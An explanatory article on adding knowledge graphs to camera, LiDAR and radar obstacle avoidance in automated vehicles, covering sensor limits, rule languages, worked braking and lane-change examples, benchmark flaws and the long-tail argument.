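# Knowledge Graphs over Camera, LiDAR and Radar for Obstacle Avoidance in Automated Vehicles: The Neuro-Symbolic Case and Its Limits

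## How an automated vehicle avoids an obstacle, and what a knowledge graph is

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. To avoid an obstacle, the computer has to find the object in its sensor data, estimate the object's position and motion, and then brake, steer around it or drive on. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of examples, now do most of the detection. In many research systems, a single network handles the whole task, from camera image to planned path.

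A smaller line of research adds a knowledge graph, a store of facts that a program can query and reason over. Each fact links named things, as in "plastic bag – has stiffness – low". A system that combines trained networks with explicit facts and rules is called neuro-symbolic, or hybrid. Supporters expect such systems to help most in situations that the training examples don't cover. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, Gilpin and Ilievski give the example of a vehicle on a rural road that meets a fallen tree branch, a kind of object it has not encountered before. It is still unclear whether a hybrid avoids obstacles better than a system that relies on perception alone, and what kind of test could show this.

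### What the sensors measure and where they fail

Most automated vehicles combine cameras, LiDAR and radar because each provides something the others lack. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, describes the differences. A camera records colour, edges and lighting, which is enough to classify an object and locate it within the image, but its distance is hard to recover. LiDAR emits laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, accurate to about 2 cm on the nuScenes cars, with a range that typically ends between 50 and 150 m. Radar does the same with radio waves, reaches 200 to 300 m, and measures speed directly from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something that moves. However, radar returns far fewer points than LiDAR. In the nuScenes data, an object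 50 m away has at most about ten radar returns, while LiDAR can still place up to a hundred points on an object at 80 m.

The table's ratings for weather and darkness come from *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin et al., 2025). Most of the failures come from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a catalogue of faults in all three sensors.

| Sensor | Measures directly | Performance in rain / fog / at night | Typical failures |
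|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, edges, texture | Poor / poor / medium | Glare, low sun, raindrops or condensation on the lens |
| LiDAR | Distance and shape | Medium / poor / high | Light-absorbing surfaces, dirt or ice on the window, pulses from other LiDARs |
| Radar | Distance and speed | High / high / high | Ghost targets, dirt on the cover, interference |

A ghost target is an object that radar registers but that isn't there. It arises when a radio wave bounces off a wall or another reflective surface on its way back. An object's material also affects detection. According to *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, metal strengthens a radar echo, wood is almost transparent to radar, and LiDAR performs poorly on dark and mirror-like objects. A wooden pallet on a foggy road should therefore be a hard case for all three sensors.

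Possenti and colleagues distinguish sensor faults from performance limits, which safety engineers treat under different standards. A cracked lens or drifting calibration is a fault and falls under ISO 26262, while fog in front of a working sensor is a performance limit and falls under ISO 21448. A knowledge graph corrects neither problem, because a graph built from detections omits any object that no sensor registers and includes ghost targets as if they were real.

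### From detection to a planned path

The traditional design divides the work among separate programs. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) names four stages: perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. For an obstacle, the steps are roughly as follows.

First, a neural network detects objects and marks each with a three-dimensional box, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence value. Wei and colleagues distinguish three ways to fuse, or combine, data from different sensors. Early fusion merges the raw data, for example by projecting radar points onto the camera image. Intermediate fusion, now the most widely used, lets a network turn each sensor's data into numerical features and merges those. Late fusion produces a separate list of objects for each sensor and then reconciles the lists.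 Possenti and colleagues caution that fusion can hide a degraded sensor without revealing which one it was.

Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, which gives each object a lasting identity and a speed. Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake.

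The list of classes limits what the first step can detect. Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 classes in nuScenes, and their detection contest covers ten. The rarest class has one example for every 10,000 of the most common. Researchers call the many kinds of rare objects and events the long tail, and a detector has few examples of them to learn from.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network, or with several networks trained together, so that every part is trained to improve the driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that in a chain of separate programs, a detector may improve on a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and each hand-over discards information. However, a joint network is harder to debug, and it may learn shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the vehicle's own speed while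 making little use of the camera. Guan and colleagues also point out that influential end-to-end models such as UniAD, from 2023, still detect, track and predict objects internally. "Perception alone" therefore means that a system's structure is in learned numbers, with no explicit layer of facts that a person could read and edit. Both a chain of trained modules and an end-to-end model can be perception-driven in this sense.

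### Time to collision

A planner also needs a measure of urgency. The classical one is time to collision: the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. Nowara, Manzour and Elias (2026), in *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes*, work it out for a car 19.0 m ahead with a closing speed of 6.4 m/s:

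19.0 m ÷ 6.4 m/s = 2.97 s

They label a time to collision under 4 s as high risk, from 4 s up to 10 s as medium, and the rest as low. One second later the car is nearer, at 15.6 m, but it has braked and the closing speed is down to 2.5 m/s. The time to collision has risen to 6.27 s, so the label drops to medium.

The measure assumes a constant closing speed and does not account for what the obstacle is. An empty plastic bag and a concrete block at the same distance and closing speed have the same time to collision, but a driver would brake hard only for the block. Facts about objects might be useful here.

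### A knowledge graph in one road scene

*A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (Luettin, Monka and colleagues, 2022) describes a knowledge graph as a set of triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail. The graph consists of an ontology and data. The ontology is the graph's vocabulary, which includes its classes, their hierarchy, the relations it allows and the axioms that constrain them, for instance that nothing is both a vehicle and a pedestrian. People or programs use this vocabulary to express the data.

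Suppose a vehicle drives along a street in lane 2 at 10 m/s. A traffic cone stands 20 m ahead in the same lane, and a cyclist is riding alongside in lane 1. A hybrid might hold these statements:

| Statement | Source | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| traffic cone – is a kind of – movable object | Ontology | Stays the same during the drive |
| traffic cone – marks – closed stretch of road | Stored fact | Stays the same during the drive |
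| object 17 – is a – traffic cone | Detector | Current scene |
| object 17 – stands in – lane 2, 20 m ahead | Detector and map | Current scene |
| cyclist 4 – occupies – lane 1 | Detector and map | Current scene |
| lane 2 – is closed beyond – object 17 | Reasoner | Current scene |

The last line needs a rule and a reasoner. A rule is a statement of the form "if these facts hold, then this one holds too". Here the rule could be that if an object of a class that marks closed road stands in a lane, then that lane is closed beyond the object. The reasoner is the program that matches rules against facts and adds the facts that follow. It concludes that the lane is closed by joining a detection to a stored fact, since no sensor measures closure itself. A second rule, for when the vehicle's own lane is closed and the next one is occupied, would yield the decision to slow down.

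The first two lines belong to a graph of standing knowledge, which defines what a cone is. The lines from the detector form a scene graph, which describes one moment in traffic, and the vehicle has to rebuild it several times a second. A single triple, "object 17 – is a – traffic cone", joins the two graphs. If the detector mislabels the cone as a pedestrian, the reasoner will apply the rules for pedestrians to it, even though its logic is correct.

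Published systems differ in which of the two graphs they contain. The three described here use graphs of the current scene. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) defines a scene as the objects around the vehicle plus the most important relations between them, and divides every lane into pieces of at most 10 m so that objects can be attached to them. *GraphPilot* (2025) has nodes for road users, for traffic lights and signs, and for the road itself, with relations such as "is in" and "controls traffic of". In *KLDrive* (2026), each detected object becomes a node that carries its geometry, motion, label and confidence, and a program computes relations such as distance when they are needed to answer a question.

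The graph that Nowara and colleagues built contains a vocabulary and scene facts, totaling 211,335 triples for 404 recorded moments. The vocabulary is small. It sorts every object into one of four types (vehicle, pedestrian, movable object, infrastructure) and has three further relations for the object's motion, its position around the vehicle and its time-to-collision risk. A query can return every object at high risk, but not whether an object would damage the car, because the vocabulary has no relation for that. Such facts have to come from other sources, and Gilpin and Ilievski suggest driving manuals and general collections of commonsense facts such as ConceptNet. Knowledge graphs in driving systems can therefore differ in how much they contain about the world beyond what the detector supplies.

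### How researchers test driving systems

Four resources recur in the literature. nuScenes is a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 s long, with human-drawn boxes around the objects. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) introduced nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities with a simulator for planners. CARLA is a driving simulator that has computer-generated streets and responds to the vehicle at every step. Bench2Drive is a benchmark inside CARLA with 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around one hazardous situation.

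An open-loop test compares a planned path with the path that a human drove, and the plan has no influence on what happens next. The usual score is displacement error. In the version that *DynFlowDrive* (2026) reports on nuScenes, the planned and driven positions face each other every half second over three seconds. With planned points q₁ to q₆ and driven points p₁ to p₆, the average displacement error over the whole period is

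(‖q₁ − p₁‖ + … + ‖q₆ − p₆‖) ÷ 6

Collision rate measures how often the planned path would run into a surrounding object. Both scores are flawed measures of obstacle avoidance. If the human braked behind a cone and the system plans a safe path round it, the displacement error is large. Collision rate assumes that other road users do not react to the vehicle, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026). The same paper reports that about 75% of the driving in nuScenes is straight, so even a simple network can score well.

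In a closed-loop test, the scene responds to the vehicle's actions, so mistakes accumulate. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction (0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian). A vehicle that finishes the route but hits one car scores 60. Bench2Drive's success rate counts only routes without infractions.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ widely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models. UniAD had the smallest displacement error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest score, 65.89. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, which is in the expected direction but, with only seven models, indistinguishable from chance. Scores that check a plan for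 collisions, progress and staying on the road correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight models.

Even those scores can overstate how well a model drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested leading end-to-end models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores single four-second plans from recorded moments, the models planned 86 to 95% of the turns correctly. When six models had to drive turns in closed loop, they completed only 36% on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Small errors explain part of the gap. Turning the car by 4° at the junction entry made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

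Closed-loop scores need the same scrutiny. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran a dummy driver on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive. It ignored all sensors, held 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD, another well-known model. They traced part of UniAD's result to the benchmark's controller, which often replaced the model's steering with its own. Without this substitution, UniAD's score fell to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed. The substitution can also suppress a swerve round an obstacle.

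Oracle perception means that a system receives true or human-annotated objects in place of its own detections. Nowara and colleagues built their graph this way, from the nuScenes annotations. nuPlan comes close, since its planners work from object tracks that a powerful offline program labelled with hindsight. nuPlan also leaves out heavy rain and night driving because these would have degraded the labels.

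An ablation removes one component and measures the change. When Gao and colleagues removed part of their model's training data, its pass rate fell by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points in the three simulators they used. In another experiment, turns improved in one simulator after extra training on recovery from errors, with altered route instructions mixed in. A comparison with a model trained equally long without new data showed that most of the gain came from the longer training.

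A convincing test of a hybrid system would compare two vehicles with the same sensors, trained networks and controller, only one of which has the knowledge graph. Both would drive in closed loop using their own detections, past familiar obstacles and kinds absent from the training data, with enough trials to distinguish a real gain from chance. An experiment that falls short of this supports a narrower claim. For example, if the hybrid does better with oracle perception, where the system is given the correct objects, the result shows that stored facts improve its decisions once it has the right object, but not whether its own detector would have identified that object.

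## From detected object to driving decision: how the knowledge layer works

In most hybrids, the knowledge layer runs between the detector and the planner, taking in a list of detected objects and outputting a risk, a permitted action or a cost. For example, a vehicle travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) in lane 2 of a city street, and lane 1 beside it runs in the same direction. An object lies 45 m ahead in lane 2, and the detector labels it first as a plastic bag and later as a box. The numbers and rules in this example are illustrative, but the steps follow published systems.

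### From detections to a path

A program called an adapter creates a node for each tracked object and attaches the class, position, speed and confidence that the detector and tracker supply. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that gives each road user a number that stays the same from frame to frame, so that facts from several moments attach to one node. A plain triple has no slot for the confidence value, so a system has to store it as a separate fact, use a graph whose edges carry extra values, or drop it.

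The adapter then turns geometry into relations by comparing coordinates with thresholds. Nowara and colleagues, for instance, divide the vehicle's surroundings into eight zones, with a boundary 1.75 m to either side. An object 1.7 m to the left counts as straight ahead and one 1.8 m to the left counts as ahead on the left, so a position error of 10 cm can change the relation.

The stored facts add what the sensors did not measure. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025) links each type of object to its malleability, elasticity and density. Its entry for a plastic chair describes a light, highly malleable object that is too large to pass under the car and would deliver little impulse in a collision. Stored facts can also cover movement. *Linking Sensed Images to an Ontology of Obstacles* (Schlenoff, 2002) states that a car cannot move sideways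 and reaches at most about 192 km/h, so a planner can exclude places that another car could not reach in time.

For the object in lane 2, the graph might now contain these statements:

| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| object 8 – is a – plastic bag (confidence 0.62) | Detector |
| object 8 – has speed – 0 m/s | Tracker |
| object 8 – stands in – lane 2, 45 m ahead | Geometry and map |
| lane 1 – lies beside – lane 2 | Map |
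| plastic bag – has mass – low | Stored fact |
| plastic bag – has stiffness – low | Stored fact |
| box – has mass – possibly high | Stored fact |

The entry for the box is vague because the class includes both empty boxes and boxes full of tools. Whoever writes the ontology has to choose between a typical value and the worst case.

Three rules can work on these facts:

1. If an object in the vehicle's lane belongs to a class with low mass and low stiffness, the vehicle may drive on.
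2. If an object in the vehicle's lane belongs to a class with possibly high mass, the object is an obstacle, and the vehicle may brake to a stop behind it.
3. If there is an obstacle in the vehicle's lane and the lane beside it is clear, the vehicle may change lanes.

"Obstacle" appears in the conclusion of rule 2 but is not a class, because being an obstacle is a role that depends on the vehicle, as Schlenoff, Balakirsky and colleagues (2004) explain in *Using ontologies to aid navigation planning in autonomous vehicles*. A crate of oranges is a serious obstacle to a moped but may not be one to a tank.

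With a box ahead and lane 1 clear, rules 2 and 3 both apply and permit different actions, so the system needs priorities. It could use a strict order, such as avoiding a collision first, obeying traffic law second and keeping moving third, which here favours the lane change. The order can also depend on circumstances. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) considers a vehicle stuck behind an unloading truck, with a continuous line that it may not normally cross. The paper's rule lets the vehicle cross if the opposite lane is clear and it has waited long enough. The expired wait is stored as a "driver emotion" with the value "Nervous". If the value is "Relaxed", the vehicle stays behind the truck.

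The other option is to convert everything into a single penalty score and choose the plan with the lowest score. Schlenoff and colleagues do this, but they caution that combining collision damage, traffic rules and mission goals into one number is not trivial.

"Change to lane 1" is still only a symbol, and the planner has to find a path for it. Suppose the vehicle needs 0.5 s to respond and should stop 2 m short of the box. It covers 6.9 m before it responds, which leaves 36.1 m for braking, so the required deceleration is

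13.9² ÷ (2 × 36.1) = 2.7 m/s²

For the lane change, the vehicle has to move 3.5 m sideways in the 2.74 s that remain before it reaches the box. If the sideways acceleration follows a smooth sine curve, its peak is

2π × 3.5 ÷ 2.74² = 2.9 m/s²

Both are firm but manageable. The four combinations then come out as follows:

| Label | Lane 1 | Rules that apply | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | Clear | 1 | Drive on |
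| Plastic bag | Blocked | 1 | Drive on |
| Box | Clear | 2 and 3 | Change lanes |
| Box | Blocked | 2 | Brake at 2.7 m/s² |

### What the graph changes and what it takes on trust

The time to collision is 3.2 s in all four rows. A planner that has no graph and treats every object in its lane as an obstacle would change lanes or brake in each case, so it would do the same as the hybrid when the object is a box. The graph changes the decision only for the bag, where it makes the vehicle less cautious. This can still improve safety, because a needless stop may cause a rear-end collision and a needless lane change brings the vehicle close to other traffic. Schlenoff and colleagues similarly reason that hitting a newspaper on the road does no harm, while a lane change always adds risk.

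The gain depends on the detector labelling the object correctly. Suppose it mislabels a box and corrects the label after one second. The vehicle is now 31 m away. Braking takes 4.4 m/s² and a full lane change about 7.3 m/s² sideways, so the priority order that favoured the lane change now leads to the harsher manoeuvre. The planner must therefore be able to reject an action and try the next one. If the correction takes two seconds, the vehicle needs 11.7 m/s² to stop before the box, more than the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres usually achieve on dry asphalt. Even with full braking, it hits the box at about 19 km/h.

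Rule 1 also looks only at the top label. The detector gave the bag a confidence of 0.62, so the rule ignores the remaining 0.38. If all of that remainder belongs to the box, and hitting a box is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, driving on has an expected loss of 0.38 × 100 = 38, against 1 for braking. Driving on is the better choice only if the probability of a bag exceeds 0.99. A hybrid can include such a threshold in the rule, but the threshold is reliable only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right.

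The knowledge layer also takes two other inputs from perception without checking them. Rule 3 requires lane 1 to be clear, but if the detector misses a motorcycle there, the graph still records the lane as clear. Rule 1 requires a detector that can output "plastic bag". The ten classes of the nuScenes detection contest include neither bags nor boxes, so a detector trained only for that contest could not trigger any of the stored facts in the example.

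### Three kinds of rule language

A reasoner can only draw the conclusions that its language allows. Most driving ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language. OWL is based on description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and checking what belongs to them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes A.U.T.O., an ontology of 26 OWL files. One file defines a class of objects that can move but are standing still, and the reasoner assigns a vehicle to this class when the facts about the vehicle fit the definition. Schlenoff and colleagues used the same mechanism to classify damage. In their ontology, any situation that involves a car and a small, dense object belongs to the class "moderate vehicle damage", so the reasoner puts a situation in which a Toyota Corolla encounters a brick into that class.

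OWL definitions are awkward for conditions that link several things at once, such as a vehicle, an obstacle and two lanes. The Semantic Web Rule Language, SWRL, adds rules with variables. Rule 3 would look roughly like this, where ∧ means "and" and each letter can stand for any object or lane:

`Obstacle(x) ∧ isIn(x, m) ∧ isIn(ego, m) ∧ isBeside(k, m) ∧ Clear(k) → mayChangeTo(ego, k)`

OWL and SWRL were developed for web data, and two of their properties cause problems on a road. They can add conclusions but never withdraw them, and they let an object belong to two classes unless the ontology rules it out. If the detector relabels object 8 from bag to box and the program adds "object 8 is a box" without removing the old label, the object is both a bag and a box, and the vehicle still has permission to drive on. If the ontology states that nothing can be both, the whole graph becomes contradictory.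 Morignot and Nashashibi avoid the problem by reasoning over a single time step and updating the situation before the next one.

The languages also treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so a reasoner cannot conclude that a lane is clear because the graph lists no vehicle in it. Morignot and Nashashibi had to use another program to maintain a list of clear lanes. Schlenoff and colleagues found that they could not directly express in description logic that a collision raises existing damage by one level.

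Answer set programming works differently. A rule in this language may refer to the absence of a fact:

`clear(K) :- lane(K), not occupied(K).`

This means that lane K is clear if nothing in the program shows that it is occupied. Defaults with exceptions become easy to write, such as "a bag is harmless unless something shows that it is full". Answer set programs can also rank preferences by level, and the solver satisfies the highest level as far as possible before it considers the next, which fits the priority step well. The drawback is that a missed detection now leads the program to conclude that the lane is clear, whereas OWL would have drawn no conclusion.

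In *Scene Understanding of Urban Road Intersections with Description Logic*, Hummel, Thiemann and Lulcheva used description logic for a related task, narrowing down the possible layouts of an intersection from camera data and a digital map. They named answer set methods as a next step. An answer set solver can construct complete layouts that fit the evidence, whereas description logic yields only conclusions that are certain.

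Markov logic attaches a weight to each rule, so that a scene which breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a scene x is

P(x) = exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …) ÷ Z

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that scene, and Z is the sum of the same expression over all possible scenes. Suppose one rule, with weight 2, holds that an object labelled as a bag is soft. Another, with weight 1, holds that an object which stays still when a car passes close by is not soft. The detector reports a bag, and the object did not move when the car ahead passed it. A soft object fits the first rule and breaks the second, which gives e² = 7.4. A hard object does the reverse, which gives e¹ = 2.7. The probability that the object is soft is therefore 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 2.7) = 0.73. With the costs assumed above, the vehicle should brake.

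Driving research has used Markov logic mainly to reason about other road users. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) describes a system that uses a Markov logic network to infer the probability of each intended behaviour in the current situation. Someone has to set the network's weights or learn them from data. The sum Z has a term for every possible scene, and twenty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a million scenes, so practical systems usually approximate Z.

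| | OWL with SWRL | Answer set programming | Markov logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Unknown | False, where a rule uses "not" | Has a probability |
| Facts and rules conflict | The graph is contradictory | No solution, or the one that breaks the least important preferences | The scene is less probable |
| Output | Conclusions that are certain | One or more complete scenes | Probabilities |

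None of the three is best for the whole task. OWL suits the stable vocabulary, answer set programs suit defaults and priorities, and Markov logic's weighted rules suit an unreliable detector. The difficulty in the bag example is the detector's score of 0.62, and only Markov logic has a built-in way to handle it.

### Four places where knowledge can enter

In the bag example, the system uses its graph when it decides what to do. Knowledge can also enter a driving system during perception, as the representation of the scene, or as a training signal.

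Stored facts help the perception stage determine what is in a scene. Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs of Driving Scenes*, give the example of a ball on a residential street, which suggests that a child may be nearby. They converted several driving datasets into OWL-based graphs, with about 6.3 million triples for nuScenes alone. A program trained on such a graph predicts which kinds of entity are missing from a scene, and its top guess was right 87% of the time. Unlike the bag rule, this kind of knowledge makes a vehicle more cautious. However, a predicted child has no position, so the planner can slow the vehicle but has no specific location to steer around. KLDrive also uses a trained energy-based model at this stage to help build its graph from uncertain detections.

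A graph used as a scene representation gives another program an organised description of the scene and makes no decisions itself. Nowara and colleagues present a graph of this type, intended for programs that predict what other vehicles will do. The advantage is that every such program can query the same facts, but whether driving improves depends on how the program uses them.

The graph's output can be binding or advisory. It is binding in the bag example, where the planner may choose only among permitted actions. Liu and colleagues built an advisory version. Their ontology has modules for road users and road layout, for time, for motion events, for unexpected events and for risks. SWRL rules run until they produce no new facts, and every risk rule produces the same relation, "poses a risk to", between two road users. The rule that fired identifies the type of risk. A program translates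 the results into plain text and passes them, with camera images, to a vision-language model, whose internal state guides a network that generates the path. The network can still produce a path that ignores the risk, because no rule blocks it.

Liu and colleagues designed this system to address a weakness of retrieval systems, which search a store of safety rules for those that resemble the current scene. A rule about cars cutting in is relevant whenever a car drives alongside, but it applies only if that car is moving into the automated vehicle's lane. A retrieval system leaves the language model to check whether the rule applies, whereas the SWRL rule fires only when the scene facts meet all its conditions. Errors in those facts can still cause the rule to fire wrongly or not at all.

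Binding rules are also useful before a vehicle drives. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) proposes SWRL rules that derive which manoeuvres a specification allows in a given scene. It recommends the method especially for design time, when developers define the known situations themselves, and leaves the handling of uncertain perception to the vehicle's technical implementation.

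Knowledge can be used to train a network without being consulted while the vehicle is driving. Luettin and colleagues describe a road-sign recogniser trained this way. Its developers stored background knowledge about the signs in a graph and converted the graph into vectors, or lists of numbers. During training, the network learned to place each image close to the vector for its class. This approach needs no reasoner in the vehicle and adds no delay, but it leaves no explicit facts that an engineer could inspect or correct later. A vehicle that uses knowledge only in this way is perception-driven on the road.

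The effect of a wrong label depends on where knowledge enters the system. If it enters at the decision stage, the wrong label selects the wrong facts and nothing downstream corrects the error. If it enters during perception, other facts about the scene can count against the label, for example that an object labelled as a bag has not moved in the wind. Bag-or-box proposals usually place the knowledge at the decision stage, where it is easiest to read but most dependent on the detector.

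### From NIST's obstacle ontology to the intersection systems

The idea is more than twenty years old. Schlenoff's 2002 paper, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described a project that had only just begun. It arranges objects in a hierarchy in which each class inherits the attributes of the classes above it, so a car has the attributes of vehicles, of moving objects and of objects in general. Every object has an attribute for how bad a collision with it would be. Schlenoff also set out the steps from sensor data to symbol: detect that something exists, identify its parts, and match them with a known class. He calls object recognition very difficult, treats it only briefly and reports no test.

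Two years later, Schlenoff and colleagues at NIST and the aircraft maker Boeing connected the ontology to a planner. The planner simulates possible actions such as braking or changing lanes. Whenever a simulated path meets an object, it sends the ontology the type of vehicle, the object, the payload, the closing speed and any existing damage. The ontology returns the expected damage to the vehicle, the object and the payload on a five-level scale from "none" to "catastrophic". Another module converts the damage into a cost, and a search picks the path with the lowest cost. The team tried the damage classification on invented situations, assuming head-on collisions with stationary objects. They left open, among other questions, where an ontology adds anything over methods without one.

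In the 2010s the emphasis moved from obstacles to traffic rules, above all at intersections. In *Traffic intersection situation description ontology for advanced driver assistance* (2011), Hülsen, Zöllner and Weiss modelled roads, lanes, vehicles, signs and lights so that a reasoner could apply traffic rules to complex junctions. Later that year, *Asynchronous real-time framework for knowledge-based intersection assistance* (2011), also from Hülsen's group, described a simulation that ran with very short update cycles while the knowledge base was updated separately, because reasoning was "time expensive". Assistance functions queried the knowledge base once it had finished reasoning.

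Armand, Filliat and Ibañez-Guzman (2014), in *Ontology-Based Context Awareness for Driving Assistance Systems*, moved from simulation to a real car. Their ontology has 14 SWRL rules, some of which pass a consequence from one road user to the next. In one hand-written scene, three cars approach a stop sign at 50 km/h. The front car is 20 m from the sign and has to stop. The middle car is 35 m behind it and has to stop too, because the ontology counts a car as following another if the gap is under 3 s, or 42 m at that speed. The rear car is 30 m further back and has to stop for the same reason. Time to collision would not reveal this while the cars travel at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero.

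*Core Ontologies for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2015) describes a knowledge base of 36,424 triples with separate ontologies for maps, driving actions and cars. When the system detects another vehicle, it chooses among "Stop", "Go", "ToLeft" and "Give Way" according to right-of-way rules and sends the result to the path planner. Zhao, Ichise and colleagues built the system for narrow roads and for intersections without traffic lights, which they also studied in *Ontology-Based Driving Decision Making* (2017).

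The table gives the reasoning times that three of these groups reported, and how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

| System | Set-up | Reasoning time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morignot and Nashashibi | Two hand-written scenes | 389 ms for both together | 5.4 m |
| Armand and colleagues | Real car on closed roads, laptop computer | 71 ms on average | 1.0 m |
| Zhao and colleagues | Map of a ward of Nagoya, right-of-way decisions | About 150 ms per decision | 2.1 m |

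These delays were tolerable for advice on right of way, and current computers are faster. But a reasoner that takes 71 ms per answer delivers only about 14 answers a second, far too few for the design of Schlenoff and colleagues, whose planner needed up to a few hundred. A system needs fewer answers if it reasons about the scene once per cycle and lets the planner reuse the result. The car of Armand and colleagues did this at every GPS update, twice a second, or every 6.9 m at 50 km/h.

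Armand and colleagues warned that an ontology takes longer to reason over as it grows, and advised extending it sparingly. But the case for adding knowledge to obstacle avoidance rests on rare objects, and covering them requires many classes and facts.

The tests were also narrow. Armand and colleagues drove one scenario with a second car, a pedestrian, a crossing and a stop sign, and checked that their system drew the right conclusions at the right moments. Morignot and Nashashibi checked that their system inferred the expected motions in two scenes. Neither group compared its system with one that lacked the ontology. None of the intersection systems stored facts such as mass or stiffness, so they would not have distinguished a bag from a box.

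### A current OWL graph and its validation

The nuScenes Intention Knowledge Graph, by Nowara and colleagues, is a current example of OWL in driving research. Its 211,335 triples cover 404 annotated moments, or keyframes, from ten nuScenes scenes, with 18,538 observations of 911 objects. Each observation can have a zone, a risk level and a motion label (approaching, receding or stationary).

The validation began with a study of four consecutive keyframes showing the braking car from the time-to-collision example. Half a second after the car's risk label dropped to medium, its closing speed had fallen below 0.1 m/s and it had no risk label, though it was still only 15.6 m away.

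Three quantitative checks followed. One measured coverage. All zones and risk levels occur, and the gaps have known causes. For example, 911 observations have no motion label because an object's first appearance has no earlier position to compare with.

Another check tested whether the labels agree with one another. An object at high risk should be approaching, and this held in 99.9% of cases. The two exceptions were very close to the car and closing in slowly, so they counted as both stationary and high risk. A high-risk object should also be somewhere ahead, but this held in only 89.2% of the 1,892 high-risk observations with a known zone. The other 204 were beside or behind the vehicle, because the graph computes time to collision along the straight line between the object and the vehicle, whatever their paths. A rule such as "if an object is at high risk, brake" would therefore fire for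 a car closing in from behind, where braking makes a collision more likely.

The third check tested whether a motion label still fit half a second later. It did in 92.5% of all cases, with 99.1% for receding objects, 91.0% for approaching ones and 84.7% for stationary ones, which often drift across the 0.5 m limit that separates standing from moving.

All four parts of the validation test the graph on correct objects from human annotators, so they do not measure how many of the labels would still be right given a real detector's errors. The graph has also not yet been used to make a prediction or a braking decision. Nowara and colleagues say their main next step is to link it to an intention-prediction task.

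## The argument for adding explicit knowledge, premise by premise

The case for a knowledge graph in an automated vehicle rests on four claims: training data cannot cover the long tail of rare situations, good avoidance depends on properties that sensors do not measure, logic can expose a sensor that contradicts the others, and people can inspect a decision that a program derived from stated facts. If the first two are true, a hybrid system should avoid more obstacles than a perception-driven one. The last two could hold even if it avoided no more, because they concern how easily people can find errors.

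### Rare objects and the limits of data

Li, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a typical version of the data argument in *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving*. A finite set of recordings cannot contain an endless variety of rare cases, and each further batch adds fewer new cases. A person who has seen an ostrich only in a zoo can still recognise one running along a road. Gilpin and Ilievski also consider it unrealistic to collect enough data for every rare scenario.

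How strong this argument is depends on the shape of the long tail. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare object and a car meets each kind once in 10 million km on average, so that it meets some rare object every 10,000 km. If the encounters are random, the chance that a fleet has never recorded a given kind after D million km is

e^(−D/10)

If the tail has a thousand kinds of rare object, the fleet has still missed about 37% of them after 10 million km, but has very probably recorded them all after 100 million km. If the tail has a million kinds and a car meets each once in 10 billion km, the car still meets a rare object every 10,000 km, but 100 million km of recordings contain only about 1% of the kinds. More data would therefore nearly solve the problem with a thousand kinds but barely reduce it with a million. Li and colleagues assume an endless tail. Even then, a network may cope with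 an unseen object if it resembles familiar ones.

Gilpin and Ilievski acknowledge that hand-written rules also face a long tail of rare scenarios. They consider it impractical to write rules for every scenario and warn that a large set of very specific rules can make a system less adaptable. In their example, a family of geese is crossing the street, and it is unclear whether the existing rule for an animal on the road is enough or the family needs a new one. The difference could matter, because a car that waits only until the first goose has left its lane would drive into the second.

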